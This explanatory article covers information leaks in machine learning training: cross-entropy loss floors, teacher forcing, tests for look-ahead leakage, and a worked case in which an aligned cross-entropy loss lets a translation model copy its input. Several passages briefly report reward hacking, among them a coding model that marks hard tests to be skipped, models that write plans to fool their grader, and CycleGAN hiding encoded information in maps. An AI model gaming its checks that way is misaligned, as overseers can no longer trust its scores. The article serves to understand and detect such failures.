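# How models exploit leaked information in training, and what past-only restrictions cost

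## Background: losses, teacher forcing and information a model should not have

In machine learning, a leak is information about the correct answer that a model receives during training but will not have in use. A model trained with a leak can score very well in training and still fail at its task, because it learned to rely on an input that is later missing. The classic cases come from tables of business and medical records. Leaks also occur in language models, speech recognisers and coding agents, where the leaked information often comes from the future, such as the next word, the next second of audio, or the repair that a programmer made a month later. A common remedy is a past-only restriction, a rule that each prediction may depend only on information that exists before the correct answer does.

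### Losses and next-token prediction

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on examples whose correct output, called the target, is already known. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the usual task is to predict each token from the ones before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the model's output as a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In its illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33 after "So long and thanks for".

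The standard loss for this task is cross entropy. In general it compares two probability distributions, but in running text the correct distribution puts everything on the one token that really came next, so every other term drops out and the loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches 0. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is about 0.693 nats. Suppose a half-trained model gives these probabilities to the words of "thank you for listening":

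| Correct next word | Probability given to it | Loss in bits | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| thank | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| you | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| for | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| listening | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.39 |

Training lowers the average loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four candidates at every step, one of them correct, also has a loss of two bits per word. If the word "listening" is somewhere in the model's input when it has to predict that word, the model could give it a probability of 0.99, and the loss there would fall from 2 bits to about 0.014. We can't tell from the loss alone whether such a drop came from the leaked word or from a better grasp of English.

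An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time, conditioning each token on the earlier ones. It generates "thank", appends it to its input, generates "you", and so on. GPT, Claude and Llama all work this way. A non-autoregressive model predicts many or all tokens in parallel. It could emit the four words in a single step, which is faster, but no word could then depend on which words the model chose for its neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin also class masked language models such as BERT as non-autoregressive. These models are trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides.

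### Teacher forcing

Autoregressive models are usually trained with teacher forcing, in which the training program feeds in the correct earlier words at each step, whatever the model predicted for them. If the model's best guess after "thank" is "goodness" but the correct word is "you", the program supplies "thank you" before the model predicts the third word. An alternative would be to let the model write a whole sentence and score the result. Later papers commonly credit teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*.

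Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that people too often confuse teacher forcing with the way the model later runs. In training, the input at step *i* is the prompt plus the correct tokens up to *i* − 1. In use, it is the prompt plus the model's own tokens up to *i* − 1. One well-known consequence is that mistakes accumulate in use. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is above 85%. This gap between training and use is not yet a leak in the ordinary sense, because in both cases the input is a prefix that doesn't contain the token to be predicted.

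Teacher forcing can, however, expose the target to the model. The whole correct sentence is available from the start, so the program can compute all four predictions in one parallel pass. The same words serve as inputs and targets, shifted by one place, so the input "thank" is paired with the target "you". In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, only a mask that blocks each position from reading later ones stops the model from seeing "listening" when it predicts "listening". A programming error that shifts the mask or the pairing by one place is enough to make the task trivial. With latent alignment objectives, the loss itself determines which prediction is paired with which target, so the same offset can appear without any bug.

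### What counts as a leak

The standard definition of leakage comes from data mining. Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, define it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". This definition depends on what counts as legitimate, which later writers have specified. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, asks whether the information would be legitimately available at prediction time. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) describes the same situation in practical terms, as variables that are informative about the target and present during learning but absent at deployment.

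Under these definitions, one can find leaks by comparing what the model receives in training with what it will receive in use. Information available only in training is a leak if it improves predictions of the target beyond what the remaining input allows.

Whether information counts as a leak depends on how the model will be used as well as on the information itself. In "thank you ___ listening", the last word makes it almost certain that the missing word is "for". A program that fills gaps in damaged documents can use that last word without a leak, because it will have the text on both sides of the gap when it runs. A program that writes the sentence from left to right must choose "for" before "listening" has been written. Likewise, a speech recogniser can fairly use the next second of audio if it transcribes recordings, but not if it captions live television.

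The simplest leak occurs when the input contains the target itself, as with the broken mask. The model's best strategy is then to copy the target, which requires no knowledge of English.

A leak is harder to spot when the input contains something computed from the target, because the target no longer appears in recognisable form. Target encoding, for example, replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome among the rows that share it. If that average includes a row's own outcome, the outcome enters the row's input with a weight of roughly 1/c, where c is the number of rows in the category. In a benchmark, Sharma added a purely random category to eight datasets and computed the averages before setting the test rows aside. The random category raised the test score by an average of 2.42 points of ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With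 logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the gain fell from 5.87 points at about two rows per category to 0.61 at fifty, consistent with each row's own outcome being diluted in larger categories. Sharma measured inflated test scores rather than a misleadingly low training loss, but the target reaches the input in the same way. Leaking the test rows' features without their outcomes, by including them in the statistics used to rescale the columns, had almost no average effect (−0.008 points).

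Networks can also build such a route during training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, retells a 2017 finding by Chu and colleagues about CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image. One network turned aerial photographs into maps, a second turned the maps back into photographs, and part of the loss compared the result with the original. The maps looked ordinary, but the first network had embedded in them a faint, high-frequency pattern that encoded the photograph, and the second network decoded it. For example, the second network restored black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. It would lose this apparent skill on maps from any other source, because they would lack the pattern.

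The remaining case is information from later events, which come after the target and reflect it but are not calculated from it, as "listening" comes after "for". Sharma mentions measurements taken after the outcome and future information filled into historical rows. A patient's file that lists a drug prescribed after the diagnosis reveals the diagnosis, and a code repository that includes next month's fix reveals the solution to a coding agent working on today's bug. A past-only restriction addresses this case most directly, since a date is enough to show what to exclude. Strictly enforced, it also excludes the target and everything computed from it, because none of that exists before the target does. The mask, the averages and the maps all suggest that the restriction is difficult to enforce.

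### How training finds a leak

Researchers often write that a model "games" its objective when it scores well without learning the intended task. The word does not imply that the model intends to do this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If a few weights happen to pass a trace of a leaked word to the output early in training, strengthening them helps on nearly every example, whereas the adjustments that would improve grammar differ from sentence to sentence. The model can therefore quickly come to rely on copying. Little pressure then remains to learn anything else, because with cross entropy the push on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. As p rises from 0.25 to 0.99,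 this factor falls from 0.75 to 0.01.

Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward and makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident" and that training then reinforced them. Even a capable model can exploit its reward without reasoning about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a coding model that has learned the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. Some recent models do write out plans to fool the program that grades them, and Rogero quotes several. Such planning matters a great deal for safety, but a leak can lower a loss just as well without it.

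The wider category is specification gaming, usually called reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Rogero defines reward hacking as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. Much of it involves no leak. Dharna and colleagues retell a well-known case in which an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Everything the agent observed in training would also have been available in use, but the score was a poor measure of winning. Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of the score from exploits of the training environment, though they acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Leaks are mostly closer to the second group, since the score may be sensible (predict the next word, make the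 tests pass) while the environment supplies an answer that should be absent. The terms are still unsettled, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with training and uses "specification gaming" for similar behaviour after deployment.

### Leaks and spurious correlations

A leak is easy to confuse with a spurious correlation. Højmark et al. and Rogero both cite a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. It did much worse on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. This was a spurious correlation rather than a leak, because traces of the hospital were still in every image when the classifier ran, but their connection with the disease had changed.

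Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) state this formally in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. In deployment, the spurious part is still present but carries no such information, because its relation to the target has broken. With a leak, the relation may be entirely sound, but the feature is missing in deployment. For example, "listening" does tend to follow "thank you for", but it has not been written yet when the deployed model has to predict it.

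Their own experiment shows how large the effect of a spurious feature can be. They trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values without reordering them does not change how the algorithms behave. The model reached an R² (the share of variation it explains) of 0.85 on the original test problems but only 0.23 on the stretched ones, although it could still compute every feature. A model limited to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both.

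Comparing the two lists of inputs would not reveal spurious features, since they are on both. Finding them requires data from changed conditions. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) nevertheless counts spurious features as a form of leakage, while *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, reviews the two separately. The narrower definition of leakage, which excludes spurious features, is more useful for determining what a past-only restriction can remove, because such a restriction filters information by when it becomes available, not by whether it is relevant.

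### Two meanings of "alignment" and of "causal"

In AI safety, alignment is the effort to make a system's behaviour fit human aims. Jurafsky and Martin use the word for the last stage of training a language model, in which developers use people's preferences between answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. In translation and speech research, an alignment is a matching between two sequences. Haviv, Vassertail and Levy (2021), in *Can Latent Alignments Improve Autoregressive Machine Translation?*, define it as a function from each target position to one or more consecutive predictions. For a target sentence that begins "thank you", the trivial alignment scores the first prediction against "thank", the second against "you", and so on. Below, "alignment" means a matching between sequences unless the context is human aims.

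"Causal" also has two meanings. A causal language model works from left to right, and the word refers only to order in time. Statisticians use it for cause and effect, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) does in describing a spurious correlation as an association between variables that are not causally related. An input can be acceptable in the first sense but not in the second. The marks of a particular hospital are in the X-ray before anyone makes a diagnosis, so a causal restriction in the first sense allows a model to use them, even though they do not cause pneumonia.

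## Theory: how far a leak can lower a loss, and how to test for one

When the loss is cross entropy, a leak lowers the best achievable loss by exactly the amount of information it adds about the target. This gives a rough way to judge whether a training loss is suspiciously low.

### The floor under the loss

Call the target Y and the permitted input X. Suppose that after an input x the target y really occurs with probability p, while the model gives it probability q. The model's expected loss at x is Σ p log (1/q), summed over all possible targets, and we can split it into two parts:

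Σ p log (1/q) = Σ p log (1/p) + Σ p log (p/q)

The sum Σ p log (1/p) is the entropy of the target at x. It depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The sum Σ p log (p/q), called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, so Σ p ln (q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. The floor on the average loss is therefore the entropy averaged over all inputs, which is the conditional entropy H(Y | X).

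Now add a leak Z to the input. The floor becomes H(Y | X, Z), and the difference between the two floors is the conditional mutual information:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

A leak can't lower the loss floor by more than the leak's own entropy, so a one-bit leak lowers it by at most one bit per prediction. The reduction also can't exceed H(Y | X), the floor without the leak, because the loss never falls below zero.

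Suppose a model has to predict the suit of a card drawn from a well-shuffled deck, and the permitted input gives no hint of it. The four suits are equally likely, so the floor on the loss is 2 bits. The floor falls to 1 bit if the card's colour leaks into the input, since two suits remain, and to 0 if the suit itself leaks. Real networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so suppose the model trained on the leaked colour gives 0.49 to each suit of that colour and 0.01 to each of the others, while the model trained on the leaked suit gives 0.97 to that suit and 0.01 to each of the other three. When the models are used, a random colour or suit replaces the leaked one.

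| Leak in training | Loss in training (bits) | Loss in use (bits) | Correct guesses in training | Correct guesses in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25% | 25% |
| Colour (1 bit) | 1.03 | 3.84 | 50% | 25% |
| Suit (2 bits) | 0.04 | 4.99 | 100% | 25% |

In use, all three models guess equally well, but the ones trained with a leak have much higher losses because they base confident predictions on a meaningless input. Without the 1% hedge, their expected loss would be infinite. Someone who knew the input was missing could average each model's predictions over the input's possible values and bring the loss back to 2 bits. This works here only because there was nothing else to learn about the cards. In most tasks the permitted input helps, and a model that copied from the leak during training may never have learned to use it.

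A leak's value also depends on the permitted input. If that input already showed the colour, leaking the colour again would be worth nothing, and leaking the suit would be worth 1 bit instead of 2. A leak can also be worth more combined with the permitted input than alone. Suppose the permitted input includes a coin toss, and the leak is the card's colour if the coin shows heads and the opposite colour if it shows tails. The leak alone is unrelated to the suit, but together with the coin toss it reveals the colour. Comparing each input with the target separately will not detect this leak.

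Information can leak through a choice as well as through a value. Some systems use one network to select which features to use for a prediction. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines such a selector as free of label leakage if conditioning on its selection doesn't change the label's distribution. A selector that picked the left half of a picture for cats and the right half for dogs would break this rule, whatever the halves contained. A router, which sends each token to a few of a network's many sub-networks, can leak information in a similar way.

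A trained model's loss is the floor plus its own divergence, so the drop on a training curve can be larger than the information in the leak. A badly trained card model might start at 2.6 bits and fall to 0.04 once the suit leaks, although the suit carries only 2 bits of information. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) studies language models tested on forecasting questions about past events. Its baseline, which is closer to practice, is the loss the same model would have if it used only legitimate information. The leakage is the average amount by which the test understates that loss. A question such as whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 is open to leakage if it was settled before the model's training cutoff, because the model may recall the answer.

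### Which information is permitted

The derivation takes the division between X and Z as given. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues make this division by calling a variable legitimate for a target y if the person who wants the prediction can observe it for the purpose of inferring y. The target is never legitimate for itself. A model has no leaking features if every input is legitimate. For predictions about the future, they add a "no-time-machine" requirement that each legitimate input x satisfy time(x) < time(y).

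Requiring inputs to precede the outcome is necessary but not sufficient. A blood test taken at 9:00 precedes a diagnosis made at noon, but a model that runs at 9:30 can't use the result if the laboratory reports it at 10:00. Inputs must therefore be available by the moment of prediction. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting students' results from their activity in online course systems, accordingly requires that the features at time t be a fixed function of the records dated t or earlier, and that the pipeline discard later records before it aggregates anything.

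Dates can be ambiguous too. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) examines forecasts used for bidding in electricity auctions, and permits only information available by the auction's closing time minus a margin for placing the order. Suppose an auction closes at 12:00, the margin is half an hour, and a forecast came out at 11:00 and was revised at 14:00. The forecast passes a check on its publication time, but the archive may hold only the revised numbers. A stricter check admits a forecast only if it was final by 11:30. This excludes the revised numbers, but also the original 11:00 forecast, which a bidder could have used. A past-only restriction can therefore reduce accuracy because the archive is incomplete.

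### Whole sequences and their pasts

For sequences, information theory has a way to express the past-only restriction exactly. Let the inputs be X₁, …, Xₙ, or Xⁿ for short, and the targets Y₁, …, Yₙ, or Yⁿ. A model that reads the whole input before predicting each target, along with the earlier targets, has this floor:

H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ) = Σ H(Yᵢ | X₁…Xₙ, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

If the model may read the input only as far as position i, the floor is the causally conditioned entropy, written with a double bar:

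H(Yⁿ ‖ Xⁿ) = Σ H(Yᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

Extra information never raises entropy on average, so the causally conditioned floor is at least as high as the floor given the whole input. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, survey the measure that James Massey built on this idea in 1990 while studying communication channels with feedback. Ordinary mutual information, H(Yⁿ) − H(Yⁿ | Xⁿ), is the reduction in uncertainty about the targets from the whole input. Directed information, H(Yⁿ) − H(Yⁿ ‖ Xⁿ), is the reduction from using only the inputs available when each target is predicted. For someone betting optimally on repeated horse races, it measures how much faster wealth grows with tips received before each bet. A tip about a race that is already over adds nothing. Directed information averaging one bit per race would double the factor by which wealth grows each race.

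Tsur and colleagues give an example that could illustrate a missing mask. The inputs are fair coin tosses, and each target is the next toss, Yᵢ = Xᵢ₊₁, so five tosses give four targets. A model that sees the whole sequence can copy each answer from one place to the right, for a total loss of 0. Under the past-only rule, each target is a new toss that earlier tosses don't help predict, so the total loss can't go below 4 bits. The mutual information is 4 bits and the directed information is zero.

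In general, looking ahead lowers the loss floor by the difference between the two quantities. By Massey's conservation law, that difference is Σ I(Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁; Xᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ₋₁), which measures how much earlier targets help predict the next input, given the earlier inputs. If they don't help, later inputs are useless as a leak, and banning them doesn't raise the floor. If they do help, the sum is the most that a leak of later audio could lower the floor in live captioning, whereas in transcribing recordings it is the amount of legitimate information that a past-only restriction discards.

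The formula above lets the model use Xᵢ when it predicts Yᵢ. If input and target arrive at the same moment, this may give the model too much information, so a variant uses inputs only up to Xᵢ₋₁. Directed information is also hard to compute because it involves averages over long sequences in which later terms depend on much earlier ones. Testing for a forbidden dependence is often easier than measuring it in bits.

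### Why held-out data can miss a leak

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to score a model on examples held out from training. This works well against memorisation but fails against a leak that is also in the held-out examples, because the held-out loss then measures performance with the leak available, and its floor is again H(Y | X, Z).

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper about a software package for finding leaks in biomedical data, shows the failure on a small simulated dataset of 40 patients, with three records each and three columns of random numbers as inputs. Korkmaz split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other four, so the model was never tested on a patient it had trained on. It had an AUC of 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5. Korkmaz then added a column with each patient's own average outcome and kept the split unchanged.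 The AUC rose to 0.92 even though the split was still sound, because every held-out row now contained a summary of the outcomes the model had to predict.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise argue that a clean split and a test score are not enough to support a scientific claim. They propose that researchers justify their results by answering a sheet of 21 questions. Even a clean split is difficult in forecasting, because forecasters often retrain repeatedly as time moves on, and the data they tested on becomes training data. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* points out that this makes it hard to keep the training code separate from the evaluation code, and that outsiders often have to trust that the software handles the dates correctly.

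### Checking the loss against its floor

A loss reliably below H(Y | X) proves that a leak exists, since no model can get there without one, but H(Y | X) is hard to determine. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes a case where theory gives the lowest achievable error. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus random noise with a mean of zero, so the best possible forecast is the last known value. If another method appears to do better, the cause is chance or an error in the evaluation, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation with enough data. The paper uses forecast error rather than cross entropy, but the same logic applies.

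Researchers can build such a floor into artificial data, as with the cards and the coins. Nobody knows the exact entropy of ordinary text. The loss of the best leak-free model is only an upper bound on the floor, so a new model that beats it may have a leak or may just be better. Translation also has a floor above zero, because most sentences have several good translations, but its height is uncertain. The test misses any leak that doesn't push the loss below the floor, such as one that lowers a mediocre model's loss from 1.8 to 1.2 bits when the floor is 1 bit.

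### Changing or deleting later inputs

If a prediction depends only on the past, changing the future can't affect it. In the prefix-invariance test, one alters everything after some point T, runs the model again, and checks that all outputs up to T are the same. The test needs no labels or estimate of entropy. For a language model, one could replace "listening" in "thank you for listening" with another word and check that the probabilities predicted at all four positions stay the same, apart from rounding.

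Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, used the test on small programs written by a language model to predict share prices. Such a program can use future prices in an obvious way, by dividing tomorrow's price by today's, or through an indexing mistake. On day 50, for example, a program that looks up the price from 200 days earlier reads item −150 of the list. NumPy, a standard Python library, counts negative positions back from the end, so the program gets a future price without any error message.

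Their detector first generates artificial price histories. For each test date T, it changes every later row, by different amounts for different shares, and rejects the program if any earlier output changes by more than 10⁻¹⁰. It then cuts the data off at several points and compares the outputs on the rows that remain. Cutting catches some programs that changing the values would miss. For example, a program that divides the day number by the total number of days depends on how many future rows there are, but not on the prices in them. Four language models also read the 30 programs behind the main results and judged all of them clean. Those programs had already passed the detector, so this result is little evidence of how often the models would catch a leak.

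In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on a system for detecting money laundering, automatic checks of this kind found defects that had survived review. The checks used property-based testing, in which software generates many cases in search of one that violates a stated rule. The rule here was that each feature must be correct as of its point in time.

A pass shows only that the tested changes had no effect. If a program reads ahead only when prices crash, and no artificial history contains a crash, the test will miss the leak. It also misses future information that doesn't come through later inputs. An electricity forecast revised in the afternoon may be archived under its original morning timestamp. A language model that learned about a recession in training has that information in its weights, so changing the input won't remove it.

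### Shuffling

Shuffling a suspect column among the examples keeps its values but breaks their connection with the targets. If the loss rises sharply, the model relies on that column. This doesn't prove the column is a leak, since shuffling a legitimate input that the model relies on would also raise the loss. If two columns carry the same leak, shuffling one may change the loss little because the model can still use the other.

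Another way to test for a leak is to shuffle the outcomes. Korkmaz compared a model's score on the real outcomes with its scores on shuffled ones, and counted how often the real score was significantly above chance. In simulations where the ordinary inputs were unrelated to the outcome, the test flagged every dataset that contained a noisy copy of the outcome, and 92–99% of those that contained outcomes averaged by patient or laboratory batch. It also flagged 7.8% of the clean datasets, somewhat above the intended 5%. Korkmaz attributes the excess to shuffling the outcomes without retraining the model.

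These detection rates apply only when the inputs contain no real signal. When the inputs did contain one, the test could flag clean data too, because it can't distinguish a real signal from a leak. Look-ahead is especially hard to test for. Korkmaz simulated it by moving a later biomarker reading into an earlier row. With no real signal in the data, the later reading was as uninformative as the rest, and the test flagged the altered data about as often as clean data. When there was a real signal, a positive result could have come from either that signal or the leak.

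Shuffling the targets before the pipeline computes any features is a sharper test for some leaks. Legitimate inputs lose their connection with the targets, but a column that the pipeline calculates from the targets keeps it, so a score above chance on held-out rows points to a leak. The test still misses leaks from later events recorded in the data. For example, shuffling diagnoses among patients also separates each diagnosis from the drug that a doctor prescribed because of it.

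### Letting the model run freely

Another test for autoregressive models compares the model's score under teacher forcing with the score of text it generates from its own output. If the leak came through the correct tokens supplied as input, it disappears when the model generates on its own, so a model with a nearly perfect teacher-forced loss may produce nonsense.

A smaller gap is harder to interpret, because ordinary mistakes also accumulate in free running. One can rule out accumulated mistakes by giving the model the correct earlier tokens, removing everything after them from the input, predicting a single token, and repeating this at each position. Because the model's own mistakes never enter the input, a higher loss than in the usual parallel pass means the parallel pass was using later tokens. Neither method detects a leak that remains in the prompt, such as a later fix in a coding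 agent's repository.

The free-running comparison can also expose a fault in the loss. Suppose the loss pairs each prediction with the token before the intended one. Under teacher forcing, that token is already in the input, so the model can copy it and reach a loss near zero. The network never uses later tokens, so it passes every prefix test on its outputs. But when it generates text from its own outputs, it repeats the last token indefinitely.

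## Controlled experiment: a translation model that learns to copy its input

Haviv and colleagues encountered this fault in a real translation model in 2021, after replacing its cross entropy loss with one that computes its own alignment between predictions and targets. Within one pass through the training data, the loss was close to zero on both training and held-out sentences, yet the trained model consistently translated test sentences as empty strings. The program had no bug, and the same loss had improved a different kind of translation model by about five points the year before.

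### Why some losses choose their own alignment

Ordinary cross entropy uses the trivial alignment, which compares each predicted word with the reference word in the same position. It therefore heavily penalizes some good translations from a model that predicts all its words in parallel. In an example from Haviv and colleagues, the reference translation is "there is a tiny difference between pink and magenta", and the model predicts "very small" instead of "tiny". The extra word moves everything after it one place to the right, so cross entropy scores "small" against "difference", "difference" against "between", and so on, counting every later word as wrong.

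Teacher forcing spares an autoregressive model most of this penalty. If the model predicts "very" where the reference has "tiny", the training program supplies "tiny" at the next step, so the model can go on to "difference" and is penalized for only one word. A parallel model isn't given the preceding reference words, so it can't use them to work out how far the sentence has got.

A latent alignment objective treats the alignment between predictions and target tokens as unknown. It either sums over many alignments that keep the tokens in order or uses the best one.

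### Connectionist temporal classification

Alex Graves and colleagues introduced the best-known such loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in 2006 for speech and handwriting. A recording has far more slices of audio than words, and nobody has marked which slice belongs to which word. As *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on speech recognition across languages, defines it, CTC lets each prediction emit either a token or a special blank. A collapsing rule then merges identical neighbours and deletes the blanks. Any sequence of predictions that collapses to the target is a valid alignment. For the target "thank you", *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?* (2024) lists "blank, thank, thank, you" and "thank, blank, you, blank" among the valid ones. (A word that really occurs twice in a row needs a blank in the middle, or the rule would merge the two.)

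The probability of an alignment is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the probability of the target is the sum over all valid alignments, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. Suppose a model makes three predictions for "thank you", with these probabilities (the remainder goes to other words):

| Token | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| thank | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
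| you | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| blank | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

The model has the right words one place too late. Five alignments collapse to the target:

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| blank, thank, you | 1/8 |
| thank, thank, you | 1/16 |
| thank, you, you | 1/32 |
| thank, blank, you | 1/64 |
| thank, you, blank | 1/64 |
| Sum | 1/4 |

The CTC loss is therefore 2 bits. It would be 6 bits if the only alignment allowed were "thank" first, "you" second and a blank third.

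Listing the alignments is infeasible for real sentences, because a 30-token target with 60 predictions can have more than 10²³ of them. CTC instead uses dynamic programming, which computes the sum from smaller subproblems and stores each intermediate result once.

In *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation with Latent Alignments*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2020) note that CTC assumes the matching between predictions and target preserves order, and that the target is no longer than the sequence of predictions. These assumptions suit speech better than translation, because translations reorder words and are often longer than the source. To make room for longer translations, they stretched the sequence of predictions by a fixed factor, in practice to at least twice the length of the source sentence.

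### Aligned cross entropy

Ghazvininejad, Karpukhin and colleagues (2020), in *Aligned Cross Entropy for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, designed a loss specifically for parallel translation. Aligned cross entropy (AXE) picks the single cheapest alignment. An alignment α assigns each target token Yᵢ to one prediction, number α(i), without going backwards. Its cost is

−Σ log P_α(i)(Yᵢ) − Σ log P_k(blank)

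where the first sum runs over the target tokens and the second over the predictions k that no target token uses. Several neighbouring target tokens may share one prediction, so AXE can match sequences of any two lengths.

Haviv and colleagues describe both losses with four operators, each of which extends a partial alignment by one move:

| Operator | Move | CTC | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | Score the next prediction against the next target token | yes | yes |
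| Delimiter | Score the next prediction against the blank and stay at the same target token | yes | yes |
| Clone target | Score the next prediction against the same target token as the last one | yes | no |
| Clone prediction | Score the same prediction against the next target token as well | no | yes |

The dynamic program fills a grid. The cell in row i and column j holds the lowest cost of matching the first i target tokens with the first j predictions, and the program computes it from the neighbouring cells. For the three predictions above, the costs in bits are:

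| Matched so far | 1 prediction | 2 predictions | 3 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| thank | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| thank you | 6 | 4 | 3 |

AXE can reach the bottom right cell in three ways. Aligning "you" with the third prediction adds 1 bit to the 2 bits for "thank" after two predictions, for a total of 3. A delimiter adds 2 bits for a blank to the 4 bits in the cell on the left, for a total of 6. The cell above holds 4 bits, for an alignment that has scored the third prediction against a blank. Cloning that prediction to score it against "you" as well adds 1 bit, for a total of 5. The minimum is 3 bits, from the alignment "blank, thank, you". AXE can therefore shift the whole target by one place and add only the loss for one blank.

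Ghazvininejad and colleagues multiply the loss for cloning a prediction by a factor δ because a model that skips too many target words translates worse. They tried values of δ from 1 to 5. Training took about 1.2 times as long as with cross entropy.

AXE was tested on six translation tasks using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The models trained with the two losses had the same architecture, and each translated in a single parallel pass.

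| Translation task | Cross entropy | AXE |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 18.05 | 23.53 |
| German to English | 21.83 | 27.90 |
| English to Romanian | 27.32 | 30.75 |
| Romanian to English | 28.20 | 31.54 |
| English to Chinese | 24.23 | 30.88 |
| Chinese to English | 13.64 | 19.79 |

The average gain was 5.2 points. An ordinary autoregressive transformer still scored higher, at 27.61 for English to German. The gain grew with sentence length, as expected if misplaced words were the problem. For English to German, it was under 2 points for translations of fewer than 10 tokens and almost 12 points for those of 50 or more. The share of repeated tokens, a sign that a model is mixing several translations, fell from 16.72% to 1.41%.

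During training, the program showed these parallel models a random subset of the correct target words, masked the rest, and scored only the masked ones. Revealing some words gave better results than masking them all, by about one point on English to German. The models could not copy the masked words, however AXE shifted the alignment, because the input did not contain them in any position.

### Aligned cross entropy with teacher forcing

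Haviv and colleagues tested whether AXE would also help autoregressive models. They used IWSLT'14 German–English, a small standard dataset of roughly 150,000 sentence pairs from translated talks. Their transformer had a six-layer encoder that processes the German sentence and a six-layer decoder that generates the English one. They trained it with teacher forcing for up to 50,000 steps, using the default settings of fairseq, a widely used software package. They replaced cross entropy with AXE, added the blank to the vocabulary, and deleted blanks from the finished translations.

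The training loss and the validation loss, which was measured on sentences outside the training set, both approached zero within one pass through the training data. On the test set the model scored 0 BLEU because it output only blanks, and deleting them left an empty string. For comparison, *CTC Alignments Improve Autoregressive Translation* (Yan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2022) reports 32.8 BLEU on this dataset for an ordinary autoregressive model trained with cross entropy.

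The validation loss gave no warning because it also uses teacher forcing, so the leak was present there too.

To find out what the model had learned, Haviv and colleagues looked at AXE's alignments for a sample of training sentences. Every alignment consisted of a delimiter, then a run of aligns, then one cloned prediction at the end.

### "Thank you for listening", step by step

One of their examples is the German sentence "danke fürs zuhören". Its reference translation is "thank you for listening", followed by a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, so there are six target tokens and six predictions. Teacher forcing supplies all the earlier target tokens at each step, but the table shows only the most recent one.

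| Step | Newest token in the input | Prediction, with its probability | What AXE scores it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | blank (0.999) | blank |
| 2 | thank | thank (0.995) | thank |
| 3 | you | you (0.999) | you |
| 4 | for | for (0.999) | for |
| 5 | listening | listening (0.994) | listening |
| 6 | full stop | full stop (0.627), end marker (0.370) | full stop and end marker |

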